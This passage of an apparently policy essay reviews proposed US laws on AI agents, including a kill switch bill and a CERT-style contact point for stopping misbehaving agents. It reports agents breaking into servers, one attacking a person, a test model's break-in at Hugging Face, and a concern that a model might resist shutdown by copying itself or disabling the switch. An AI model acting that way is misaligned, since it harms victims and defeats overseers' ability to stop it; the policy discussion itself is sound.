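The draft mainly protects the agent's user. An agent must not cause its user foreseeable harm or act against the user's reasonable expectations. The draft also includes a general duty to act with ordinary care, which a court might extend to outsiders, but none of the duties mentions them. The agent must keep records and show them to the user, except any the user has told it to delete. A hobbyist who runs his own agent is both provider and user, so this rule would let him delete the records that the repair firm would need.

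The bill would mostly help openness, because it would stop large platforms from shutting out agents that compete with their own. How much it would harm privacy depends on what registration involves. CyberScoop's *Warner bill would create federally vetted list for secure, trustworthy AI agents* reports that providers would have to link each agent to its human operator's identity. Goodman doubts that the FTC is independent enough to be the registrar, now that the Supreme Court has upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners. A government list of everyone who runs their own agent would be more worrying if the agency keeping it were not independent.

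Warner introduced the bill as S. 5051 on July 21, 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It appears to have gone no further, and it will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January.

### The kill switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a 2026 U.S. House bill, would require the largest AI companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. It would cover only companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from a system that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. It would exempt anyone who operates a system, or makes one available, only for personal, academic or non-commercial use. A lawyer interviewed by TechTarget thought few companies would reach the revenue threshold, and that this should reassure "the everyday deployer".

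The bill could still affect a hobbyist through the company that supplies his model. That company would have to be able to suspend a single account that posed a risk of breaking the law or its terms of service. Model providers can generally do this already, so the larger change is that the Department of Homeland Security could order a suspension after a "covered incident", which companies would have to report within 15 days. A company that broke the rules could owe up to $2 million for each day, and ten times as much if it ignored an emergency order.

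Covered incidents include unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage, far more than the repair firm's $12,500. They also include a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, regardless of how much damage it causes. MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh might qualify. The synthesiser agent's conduct probably wouldn't, because the agent pursued the goal its owner had set and only the means were unlawful.

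The AI kill switch bill does not count structured testing as a covered incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the Hugging Face break-in, which helped bring the bill attention, began inside a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model. The bill's text may have come too early to address this, since it is dated July 13, eight days before OpenAI admitted that its agents were responsible.

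A shutdown order would not work against an open-weight model on a home computer, because its maker can't reach the copy. The revenue threshold exempts most projects that give models away. But a company that sold access to a model and also let people download it could struggle to comply, because it could not stop the downloaded copies. If regulators insisted, it might stop releasing downloadable models. Semafor also raises the concern that a capable model might resist shutdown by copying itself elsewhere or disabling the switch.

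The bill would also reduce customers' privacy. A company has to monitor how people use its models to notice dangerous patterns, and an emergency order would require it to preserve records that may include innocent customers' activity. Non-public information that companies gave the department would be exempt from freedom of information laws, so outsiders might learn little about what had gone wrong.

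In late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Ted Lieu, its sponsor, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. House Democrats elected him caucus chair on November 18, so he will have more influence if he has to reintroduce it.

### An emergency contact point

None of these proposals gives the repair firm anyone to call. Sen. Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which he announced with the AI AGENT Act, comes closest. His office's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026) describes a voluntary system for reporting AI safety incidents, modelled on the one in aviation. That could help developers, but it would not get an agent stopped immediately.

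CERT is a better model for that. The repair firm would give a duty officer the time of the login, the address it came from and the address of the firm's server. The officer would send these to the internet provider and the main model providers. Each could search its records and warn the customer or suspend his account, without telling the firm or the officer who he was. The firm would no longer have to guess which model was involved, and a hobbyist who used several providers would be less likely to escape notice.

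The team could reach most hobbyists who use a home connection or a commercial account, but not someone running an open-weight model behind a VPN, unless the VPN company kept records and cooperated. At least at first, the team would not need the power to compel anyone, since CERT had no such power and a company whose model is breaking into servers has its own reasons to want to know.

The main privacy risk is that every complaint would start a search through many people's sessions. Limiting each search to one address and a few minutes, and deleting the query afterwards, would help. People would also file false complaints to get a rival or a critic cut off. Suspensions should therefore be short unless the provider finds evidence in its own records, and the customer should be able to appeal to a person.

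Nobody appears to have set up such a contact point for agents, although a national response team could probably add one to its existing work. Staffing it may be the hardest part. Companies increasingly use AI to read their logs, and the same software can write complaints about the suspicious logins it finds. The duty officer might soon receive more plausible reports than anyone could check by hand, as curl's maintainers have.
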